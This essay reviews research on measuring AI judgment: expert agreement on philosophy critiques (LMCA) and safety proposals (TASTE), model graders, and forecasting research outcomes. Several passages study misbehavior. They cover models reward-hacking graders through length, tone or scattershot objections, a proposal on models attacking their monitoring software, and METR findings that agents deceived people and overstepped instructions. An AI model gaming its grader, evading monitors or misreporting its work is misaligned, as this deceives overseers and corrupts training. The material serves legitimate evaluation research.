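The text about freedom claims that poverty doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people reduces freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Neither can ever walk, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. All four raters agreed that the critique targets the position's central claim, but they disagreed about how compelling the intuition is. Emery Cooper alone rated most of LMCA. If that had been true of this critique, a model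 that agreed with the other three experts would have lost marks.

The text about relocation argues that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. One rater may assume the text already accounts for this objection, because the author presumably knew it, while another may think the text needed to answer it. Both texts concern political values, where people's intuitions probably correlate with their conclusions, although two cases are too few to show a pattern.

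### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 research proposals that people had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, and kept 45 of the questions. Opus wrote many new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three per question. All the remaining proposals are for empirical safety research. One would test whether a model can attack the software that monitors it more successfully after seeing how that software behaves.

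Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical output from a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, four researchers first scored the proposals alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, which took about an hour for five questions, and each researcher revised their scores.

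The two pairs didn't discuss the question with each other, so each pair could serve as held-out raters for the other. LMCA's test had no such check, because all its raters took part in the same discussion. For proposals written in answer to the same question, the pairs agreed on which was better this often:

| Confidence of the researcher being checked | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
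| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only strong-confidence judgments. Across all judgments, discussion didn't raise agreement. Among strong-confidence judgments, agreement rose by nine points, but with only about 60 to 70 comparisons on each side, that rise could easily be due to chance.

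Some evidence suggests that the rise is real. When the team averaged the two partners' scores from before they talked, agreement with the other pair was only 57%, so discussion seems to do more than cancel out random errors. Keeping only the judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion also raised agreement for all seven researchers who had any, though four of them had four or fewer comparisons each. Perhaps discussion mainly taught researchers when to be confident. For example, a researcher whose partner points out a flaw she missed may keep her preference but stop calling it strong.

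To get clearer cases, the team kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Too few pairs from the same question passed this filter, so the team also compared proposals written for different questions. One proposal then appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs in the final benchmark. Excluding seven pairs with no clear held-out preference, held-out scores agreed with the label 77% of the time.

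The 77% depends on which pairs the team dropped to apply that limit, and other choices gave between 70% and 82%. Without the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement is about 70%. Researchers seem to agree more often than chance on these clear cases, but the figure could easily be several points too high or too low.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. Because a model did the sorting, the share of disagreements attributed to each cause is rough.

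| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing passages or gaps in someone's knowledge, which a conversation can often fix. The two largest causes are harder to resolve through discussion. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. By the end they understood each other, but both kept their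 original rankings.

Experiments could eventually settle many disagreements about what a technique will do, but not disagreements about how much novelty should count. Those are more like the disagreement about the intuition in the freedom example.

### Comparing critiques with proposals

A distance of 0.07 and an agreement rate of 77% measure different things. If every critique in a set deserves between 0.4 and 0.5, two raters can be very close on average and still rank the critiques in opposite orders. LMCA's closest equivalent to TASTE's measure is the ranking error, which also compares items in pairs. The experts' ratings from before the discussion had a ranking error of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, while guessing scored 0.173 on the full dataset. Even the worst expert's error was therefore only about 14% of what we would expect from guessing, whereas the researchers in TASTE,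 before filtering, did hardly better than guessing. The LMCA test is small, and its final average again includes the raters' own views, but the difference seems too large for the choice of measure to explain.

One likely reason is that critique raters can see everything they have to judge, whereas proposal raters have to predict what the experiments will find and whether anyone will need the result. When judging alone, the TASTE researchers also had only about six minutes per proposal, including time to write comments.

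The range of quality probably also affects how much experts agree. LMCA contains many hopeless critiques, which are easy to agree on. The proposals in TASTE all came from one model, which had already filtered out its weaker ones, and even excellent judges would often disagree about which of two similar proposals is better.

Reviewers of grant applications, who also have to forecast the value of research, often agree no better. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a study in which a single reviewer's rating had a reliability of 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 in the sciences. If the LMCA ratings have the reliability of 0.72 that their estimated ceiling implies, matching it would take the average of about ten reviewers who each have a reliability of 0.21. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) studied applications to the US National Institutes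 of Health (NIH) and concluded, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

Other grant schemes have reported much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European research programme, found that reviewers agreed closely even before they met. It suggests that this may be partly because the applications were so good. But if nearly all the applications deserve high marks, reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing on which is best.

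Experts can also disagree when they are judging something other than a forecast. The philosophers who judged counterexamples for Drucker and Mahowald were given both the definition and the case, but still agreed poorly. LMCA may therefore have achieved better agreement partly because its rubric was detailed and its raters had worked with it for a long time.

### Correction or conformity

Discussion can bring people's judgments closer together because they notice their mistakes or because somebody gives in. Both make a group look more reliable. To tell them apart, researchers need a second group that discusses the same items separately. If discussion corrects mistakes, the two groups' judgments should also move closer to each other.

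Experts did not agree enough in an experiment with grant applications. Experienced NIH reviewers on four mock panels scored the same applications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels after discussion, and −0.05 between panels. Each panel had settled on its own standard, which Carnes and Pier link to how much the reviewers talked about the scores themselves, though four panels are too few to be sure of the cause.

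The machine learning conference NeurIPS ran a much larger test in 2021, when two separate committees reviewed each of 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers talked, and at 0.586 afterwards. On 24 of the papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so an author who had heard from only one of them would have thought the verdict was clear. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes much the same result from the conference's first such experiment, in 2014.

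One simple form of conformity is following whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, tested for this on 1,544 borderline papers at another machine learning conference. They asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion and found no evidence that who went first affected the decision. But those reviewers were anonymous to each other and communicated in writing. The LMCA raters held meetings, and most were co-authors, so social pressure could have worked differently among them.

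The best evidence in LMCA that raters corrected mistakes comes from before the meetings. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings alone, without seeing the other raters' scores, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult models' ratings, but the team's impression was that these helped much less than checking again. Much of her initial distance therefore seems to have come from haste or oversight. The other raters may have moved towards her during the discussion, so a comparison with their ratings from before it would be more convincing, but Cooper and colleagues don't report one.

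In both peer-review experiments, discussion increased agreement between separate groups little or not at all, and TASTE shows the same pattern except when only strong-confidence judgments are counted. The agreement LMCA's raters reached after their meetings is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are right. Their independent ratings are better evidence, and so is the improvement from raters checking their own scores alone. Test designers could get that improvement with little effort by asking every rater to review her own scores before she hears anyone else's.

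### What filtering leaves out

Filtering makes a benchmark's labels more trustworthy. If other researchers reject a label half the time, a model that disagrees with it hasn't obviously made a mistake. But TASTE's filter is very strict. After discussion, only 18 of 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question (about 6%) had both strong confidence and a gap of at least two points.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of such clear cases and guesses on the rest. If clear cases make up 6% of a research team's choices, the model is right on

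0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.50 ≈ 0.52

or 52% of them. Its benchmark score would be excellent, but it would hardly help the team, whose difficult choices are mostly between proposals that look about equally good. One could reply that nobody knows the right answer in those cases, so no benchmark could include them. That is true of a benchmark built on expert preferences, and it limits what such a benchmark can show.

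Baig and colleagues also selected data at an earlier stage. They collected scores for another 24 questions, using a slightly different method and only four of the researchers. They left these scores out of the benchmark and judged them lower quality because agreement was much lower. They may be right, but low agreement can also mean that the proposals were harder to judge. Discarding data for that reason makes the reported agreement higher than the actual agreement among experts.

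LMCA has the advantage of keeping its contested critiques, but it relies mostly on Emery Cooper's ratings. Similarly, one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels in TASTE. The raters also come from a small community. TASTE drew its raters from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that these raters may not represent other safety researchers.

### Panels from rival schools

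A better test would use panels that disagree with each other about the conclusions. For example, one panel could have philosophers who accept causal decision theory, and the other could have philosophers who accept evidential decision theory. Both panels would use the same rubric to rate the same critiques, half attacking one theory and half attacking the other. Members would check their own ratings and then discuss them within their panel, without contacting the other panel until the end.

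If LMCA's central assumption is right, agreement between the two panels should be almost as high as agreement within each, and discussion should bring the panels closer together. If discussion mainly produces conformity, agreement should rise within each panel but not between them, as happened at the NIH.

The panels might also defend their own side. Suppose the causal theorists and the evidential theorists each give critiques of their own theory an average of 0.4 and critiques of the rival theory 0.6. Both panels average 0.5 overall, so the bias shows only when researchers separate the critiques by target. An evenly mixed panel would hide the bias even then, because its average would be 0.5 for critiques of either theory.

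A correlation of about 0.7 between rival panels, with no sign of such a bias, would be strong evidence that experts can set a common standard for arguments in decision theory. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that a benchmark rated by one panel mostly measures how well a model has learned that school's views. Neither result would automatically carry over to ethics or research proposals, which would need their own panels. For proposals, the rival panels could be groups of safety researchers who disagree about which dangers matter most.

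Even close agreement wouldn't rule out a mistake that both schools make. But the experiment would take each panel member only about three to ten hours, if they rated 40 short critiques at LMCA's pace of 5 to 15 minutes each.

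## Can a model grade in place of an expert?

An expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, according to Cooper and colleagues, and this limits every method that relies on experts. At ten minutes per critique, comparing 20 models on 100 new critiques each would take one expert about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. Training requires far more ratings. A run that scores 500 critiques at each of 500 steps needs 250,000, which would take the same expert about 21 years.

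A model could rate that many critiques quickly and cheaply, but its ratings would have to be close to an expert's, including on arguments no expert has seen.

### Showing the grader some rated arguments

Cooper and colleagues describe a way to grade new arguments with LMCA. Suppose the dataset has three rated arguments against a position, and model A writes a fourth. Model B reads the rubric and the three existing arguments with their ratings, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues call the resulting ratings "fairly accurate" but give no figure. With this method, the expert's work depends on the number of positions instead of the number of arguments. An expert can rate three arguments in about half an hour, and model B can then grade any number of new arguments against that position.

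The rated arguments probably help because they settle questions that the experts found hard, such as how to read the text and which objections its author has already taken into account. They can also reveal part of the answer. For example, the experts' scores for the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument show that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, so a grader that has seen them can rate any new critique that makes the same point. The examples help less with a critique that raises a point none of them mention, which is the kind researchers most want to find.

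Examples have had mixed effects on other tasks. Reznitskaya, Chukharev and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the parts of students' arguments. With examples, its F1 score for one category rose from 0.08 to 0.72, presumably because the examples showed what the researchers meant by the category. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences between safety proposals as well as the rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 48% to 54%, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. With so few pairs, either change could be due to chance.

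In their explanations, models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to prefer. Those examples came from other research questions. Cooper and colleagues use arguments against the same position, which should be more relevant, but a grader could still learn a rater's habits from them instead of what makes an argument good.

### Training a grader on expert ratings

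Researchers can also train the grader on expert ratings. LMCA has many ratings but few written explanations, so a model can't easily learn from it how experts reached their scores. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* therefore had Qwen 3.6-27B give its rating in a single pass, without writing any reasoning first.

The prompt asks for one digit from 0 to 9. The researchers look at the probability the model gives each digit and take the average. If the model gives 30% to 6, 50% to 7 and 20% to 8, its rating is

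0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.9

The same critique always gets the same rating, so averaging several attempts is unnecessary. Skipping the reasoning made the untrained model only slightly less accurate.

Training on the average alone would cause a problem. For a critique that the expert rated in the middle of the scale, the model could put half its probability on 0 and half on 9, and the average would be right. The researchers instead spread the target in a bell curve around the expert's rating. If r is that rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve, the target probability q of digit d is proportional to

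exp(−(d − r)² / 2σ²)

Training then minimises −Σ q log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each digit. This also makes sense because the expert might have given a slightly different rating on another day, so the loss should penalise a small error much less than a large one.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. The trained model beat the untrained one on all five test sets and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. It often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning in writing and averaging three attempts. One of the five training sets had just 343 critiques, which an expert could rate in about 57 hours at ten minutes each.

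Most of the improvement was in recognising bad critiques. Before training, Qwen rated 29% of the worthless model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high. This is a large improvement, with about 21 fewer serious mistakes per 100 critiques. But Qwen could also have achieved it by never giving any critique 0.9 or higher, or by learning to mark down anything that sounds like a model. The first explanation is unlikely because Qwen's ranking error also fell. To test the second, the researchers changed the wording.

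### Rewritten and translated critiques

Rewriting the critiques did not remove the trained model's advantage over the untrained model, which suggests that the trained model had not only memorised phrases that appear in bad critiques. The ratings of the rewritten critiques also stayed very close to those of the originals.

Translation into Mandarin is a harder test, because it replaces every word. Here the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. Too little training may be part of the reason. The main experiment went through the training data three times. When the researchers went through it twelve times on one split, the error fell further in both languages, although they used only 262 critiques:

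| Error on one test set | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Trained, 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Trained, 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

So the main result may understate what this training can do, though the result on one split could be due to chance. The tests make it unlikely that the grader depends on particular English words or phrases. But as the researchers acknowledge, the tests don't show that it follows the argument, because other cues survive rewriting and translation. For example, a long critique usually stays long in Mandarin, and the translation keeps the number of points, their vagueness, and any objection that models raise against almost everything.

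A stricter test would keep these features fixed and change only the logic. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument come close, because they differ mainly in their claims about which premise contains the "ought". Researchers could write a few hundred pairs like this, matched for length and style, and measure how often the trained grader prefers the correct critique.

Even a grader that passed this test might have learned any mistakes that Emery Cooper, LMCA's main rater, makes consistently.

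### Distracted by order and by the question

How the researcher presents the work can also influence a model's judgement. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two research proposals changed a model's stated probability that the expert preferred a given one by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a model might give a proposal a 60% chance when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 47.5%, which slightly favours the other proposal, but the order of the proposals affected the model's answer far more than their content did.

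Baig and colleagues averaged all their scores over both orders, which removes a constant preference for the first or second proposal. Models whose answers changed more with the order were still less accurate, so sensitivity to order seems to be a sign of weak judgment as well as a source of error. Rating one proposal at a time avoids the problem, but it didn't help much. Claude Fable 5 got 58% that way and 60% when it saw both proposals. It was also the only model that improved in both formats when given more computing time. At its lowest effort setting, it got 48% on pairs.

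The other main error was that the models often focused on how well a proposal addressed the question it was supposed to answer. Under the rubric they were given, graders should not do this, since a valuable project may answer its question only loosely. The models' explanations suggested that this focus drove their choice 42% of the time when two proposals answered the same question, and 5% of the time when they answered different questions.

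Removing the question from the prompt improved accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. That is only about three of the 18 such pairs, but it fits the explanation that a model trained to do what users ask may reward other work for doing the same. In philosophy, a similar grader might prefer a critique that replies to every paragraph of a position text over one that refutes its main premise. Researchers couldn't fix this by hiding the position text, because nobody can judge a critique without it.

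### Why studies of model graders disagree

Some 2026 studies find that models are mediocre judges of arguments, and others find that models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets and concluded that, of five skills, judging the quality of arguments was the hardest. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average F1 of 0.477 when given examples, and larger models did only a little better than smaller ones from the same family.

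Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics. The best, Llama-70B, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 with the human verdicts. The researchers then turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ so that

P(A beats B) = γA / (γA + γB)

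An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Llama-70B's ranking had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.48 with the human ranking, depending on the measure used. The models gave different verdicts on repeated runs in less than 8% of cases, so most of their disagreement with people wasn't random. In a similar study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), two small models gave very repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

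*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a better result for models. GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and five experts judged each pair without knowing which method produced each report. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

As with the noise ceiling, this is possible if the experts make random errors. Suppose that each pair has one report that experts tend to prefer, and that each expert independently chooses it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

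p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58

which gives p = 0.7. A grader that always chose the report experts tend to prefer would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, so 68% is nearly as high as possible. However, with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that 68% runs from 54% to 80%. The lower end would mean the model chose the experts' preferred report only 60% of the time.

The studies conflict partly because they describe similar levels of agreement differently. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked a model's grading of AI-written appeal judgments on 50 cases. The paper calls the agreement on the outcome, a kappa of 0.452, "substantial", while Ocampo and colleagues call their slightly higher kappa of 0.493 moderate. The experts' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.71 for logical reasoning, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts.

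The studies also differ in whose judgments they use as the standard. In the data that Ocampo and colleagues used, one crowdworker judged each pair. Nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed, so we can't calculate how well a perfect grader would have done, though we could for the research reports. When a model disagrees with a single crowdworker about the logic of an argument, the model may well be right. RAND, a research organisation, found that a model with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat human graders, but those graders weren't experts, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could replace a philosopher.

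The low scores may no longer describe the best graders available. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and many of the open models in both argument studies are older, while GPT-5.5 came out in 2026. LMCA remains the most relevant evidence for conceptual questions, because its raters are experts whose agreement with each other is known.

### Training a model to please the grader

All these studies test graders mostly on text that nobody wrote to get a high score from them. If developers use a grader to train another model, the text changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

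score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias here is whatever the grader rewards that isn't quality, such as length or a confident tone. Suppose that across ordinary critiques, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, the two are unrelated, and there is no noise. The grader's scores then correlate with true quality at

1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

A grader's scores may correlate highly with experts' scores only because ordinary critiques don't differ much in the features the grader wrongly rewards, such as length and tone. A model trained on the grader's scores can change those features far more than human writers do. If finding better objections can raise its score by at most 2 points, while length and tone can raise it by 10, it will eventually get most of its gains from length and tone. If the extra length makes the critiques worse, their quality will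 fall as their scores rise.

*Rubric Dropout* recorded this pattern in a model trained on medical questions. At first, the training grader's score and a stronger grader's score rose together. Around step 240, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%.

TASTE may have a milder form of the problem. Opus 4.6 helped filter the proposals it had written, so the remaining ones probably all looked good to Opus, even if some were much better than others. A grader with similar taste would struggle to tell them apart, which might partly explain why most models did no better than chance.

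A more accurate grader isn't necessarily a better one to train against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that graders that reason before scoring were more accurate than other graders on ordinary test questions, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers trained models against them. According to the same survey, updating a grader with new human ratings slows the problem but helps less each time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that combining several graders also reduces the problem without removing it.

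That survey also reports that a grader that wrongly rejects good work mostly slows learning, whereas one that consistently accepts a certain kind of bad work can stall or ruin it. The trained version of Qwen therefore improved in the right way when it stopped giving bad critiques 0.9. But testing it on 100 bad critiques can't show that it is safe to use in training. If it still overrated one bad critique in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake in the test. A training run that produced 250,000 bad critiques would contain about 250 of these mistakes, and each one would teach the model being trained to write more critiques like it.

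A model could also exploit LMCA's rubric under a grader that applied it perfectly, much as models exploit the gaps in a checklist. Suppose each objection a model can think of has a 20% chance of refuting the position, independently of the others. If it makes one objection, it gets an overall score of 1 when the objection works and 0 otherwise, or 0.2 on average. If it makes ten, the chance that at least one works is

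1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Even if the failed objections cut the score for a refutation to 0.5, as they might under the rubric, the average is still about 0.45, more than twice the average for a single objection. Training would favour the model that lists every objection it can think of, even though a reader would have to work out which one was right.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls training models against such graders the natural next step, and expects exploitation of the grader to be a major challenge. To test for it, researchers could train a model against the grader and save ten versions during training. Each version would critique the same 30 unfamiliar positions, and experts would rate all 300 critiques in random order, without knowing which version wrote each one. At ten minutes per critique, this would take about 50 hours. The training would be working if the experts' ratings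 rose along with the grader's. If the experts' ratings levelled off or fell while the grader's kept rising, the model would be exploiting the grader, and the version with the highest expert ratings would show roughly when to stop training.

A simpler test requires no training. A model writes 100 critiques of a position, the grader picks the best, and an expert compares it blind with a randomly chosen one. If the expert doesn't usually prefer the grader's pick, there is little reason to use that grader in training. Passing this test is weaker evidence, because picking from 100 critiques is much less likely than thousands of training steps to turn up arguments that exploit the grader's errors. Researchers could replace the experts in either test with a stronger model, as *Rubric Dropout* did, but that model might overrate the same bad arguments as the grader.

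## Do scores on small tasks predict research ability?

Developers and safety researchers would like to know whether a model that does better on a short task, such as rating a critique in minutes, would also do better on a research project that can take a person months. Little direct evidence exists for conceptual work, though several experiments are relevant.

### A rising index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three sets of short tasks: LMCA (60%), ACCoRD (20%) and DTBench (20%). Guessing would score 0, and the estimated ceiling is 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues report that scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening.

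The trend line includes only each company's most generally capable model at the time, so it would probably rise even if the index measured only general ability. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash beat their companies' other models on many outside benchmarks but not on this index, which is weak evidence that the index also measures something else. Some of these differences may be noise, and Fable 5's score comes partly from Opus 5, which answered the questions that Fable 5 refused.

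### Near-chance scores on TASTE

Models do much worse at predicting which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on TASTE at maximum reasoning effort. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Guessing would score 50%, and another researcher would score an estimated 77%. None of the other 18 models, including Opus 5, did clearly better than guessing.

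Part of the explanation is that TASTE has only 92 pairs. The standard deviation of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

so a guesser would score between about 40% and 60% on 95% of such tests. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one of them reached 60%. Fable 5's result is therefore weak evidence by itself, although its improvement with more reasoning makes pure luck less likely. Its lead also depends on the prompt. In a separate test where models saw both the rubric and examples of researchers' preferences, Kimi K3 got 66% and Fable 5 got 59%.

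Real ability can also go undetected on a small test. A model with a true accuracy of 58% would be indistinguishable from guessing on about two thirds of tests this size, and detecting the difference reliably would take around 300 pairs. But a model as good as the researchers would almost certainly have scored clearly above chance. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real.

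Errors in the labels explain less. If researchers make independent random errors, as in the calculation for the research reports that GPT-5.5 compared, agreement of 77% means that each of them picks the generally preferred proposal about 87% of the time. The other 13% of the labels are then wrong. Let m be the share of pairs on which Fable 5 picks the preferred proposal:

0.87m + 0.13(1 − m) = 0.60

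This gives m ≈ 0.64. Correcting for label errors raises Fable 5's accuracy by only about four points and leaves a model at 50% unchanged.

The labels may also reflect preferences particular to the ten researchers who supplied them. These preferences can't be purely personal, because other researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time. But all ten came from the same small community, and agreement wouldn't reveal a preference they all share, such as a liking for simple first experiments. If the labels reflect such a preference, a model with different priorities would lose marks without having made a mistake. Examples should help a model learn these preferences. They seemed to help Kimi K3, but Opus 5 did worse with them.

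The tasks also seem to require different abilities, since rating a proposal involves a forecast and rating a critique doesn't. A model could judge critiques well but forecast badly, and this probably explains more of the difference between the two benchmarks than label errors do.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

Even a perfect score on TASTE would only show that a model predicts what researchers prefer, and researchers may not prefer the projects that turn out well. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether they do, using ideas from the 2024 study in which reviewers had rated a model's research ideas above those of human researchers.

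They randomly assigned 43 of those ideas, 19 by people and 24 by the model, to 43 researchers who didn't know where their idea came from. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, with scores from 1 to 10.

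| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell by about two points overall, roughly three times as much as scores for the human ideas, and the drop was significantly larger on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but there were so few projects that the difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the model's lead disappeared, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

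The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication if it brought significant improvements. After the experiments, they could see whether the method had worked, and one of the model's ideas got a low score because it hardly improved on a simple prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and how much computing some methods needed, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

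Some of the drop may come from how the researchers carried out the ideas. The model often proposed large studies with human participants, and in six projects the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusion. The researchers also spent more time on the human ideas, an average of 113 hours compared with 94 for the model's, which may have helped the human projects a little.

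Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before the experiments was mostly only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was even moderately negative. This sounds worse for the reviewers than it is, because both sets of scores are noisy. If the scores at each stage have a reliability of 0.4, the correlation would be only

√(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4

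even if the true quality of the proposals matched that of the finished projects perfectly. Random noise can't explain why the model's ideas fell so much further, though. Reviewers seem to have systematically overrated something about them.

This is a more serious problem for TASTE than for LMCA. A model wrote every proposal in TASTE, and researchers judged them before anyone had run the experiments, so carrying out both proposals in a pair might reverse some of the labels. No experiment could show in this way that the rating of a critique of utilitarianism is wrong. Still, the study only covered ideas for new ways of prompting language models, so its result may not apply to other research.

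### Predicting which method works

Test designers can avoid relying on researchers' preferences by asking a model to predict which of two methods will perform better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built such a test from published papers. Each question describes two methods, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and the correct answer is the one that did better on more benchmarks.

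Twenty-five researchers in language technology judged 45 pairs from their own areas, with five researchers on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search the literature was right on 29 (64.4%). This is a small comparison, with a difference of only seven pairs. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the trained model got 77%, while models without this training, such as o3, did no better than guessing.

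Wen and colleagues also report that individual researchers agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Five people guessing at random would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. So the researchers mostly had no shared view of which method would win, rather than a shared view that turned out to be wrong.

The training results suggest that judging arguments and choosing experiments may be different abilities. GPT-4.1 scored 77% at predicting which method would win when it was trained on outcomes alone, but only 48% when it was trained to write out its reasoning first. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning it was trained on, which it had written itself, was often unsound. The better version gave no argument for its choices, so a test like LMCA might have missed its ability altogether.

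Wen and colleagues also tested their system on the projects that people had carried out for Si and colleagues. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so if most of the new ideas had failed, always choosing the existing method would also have scored well.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports similar success with smaller models, which matched or beat leading models after training on results from public leaderboards. The paper doesn't show that choosing ideas with such a model leads to better research.

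### When mistakes are cheap

Evidence from longer tasks also suggests that judgment is a weak point. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. Cooper and colleagues quote the report's finding that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were also weaker at stealth and at anticipating what an opponent would do.

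METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Short tests would probably miss this too, because a model that only has to score a critique has little opportunity to do it. A model might rate arguments as well as an expert and still submit untrustworthy research.

Agents can do much better when they can check their own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 found methods that reduced faults such as deception more than experienced researchers' ideas did. The agents got a score for each new method after training a small model with it, which took about 30 minutes on one GPU. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw during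 the search, so the gains were not limited to the tests they were given.

Opus 4.8 was one of the models that did no better than chance on TASTE. The two results are compatible, because an agent that can try 150 methods doesn't need to know beforehand which one is good. Suppose each method it thinks of has only a 2% chance of beating the best human idea. The chance that at least one of 150 does so is

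1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

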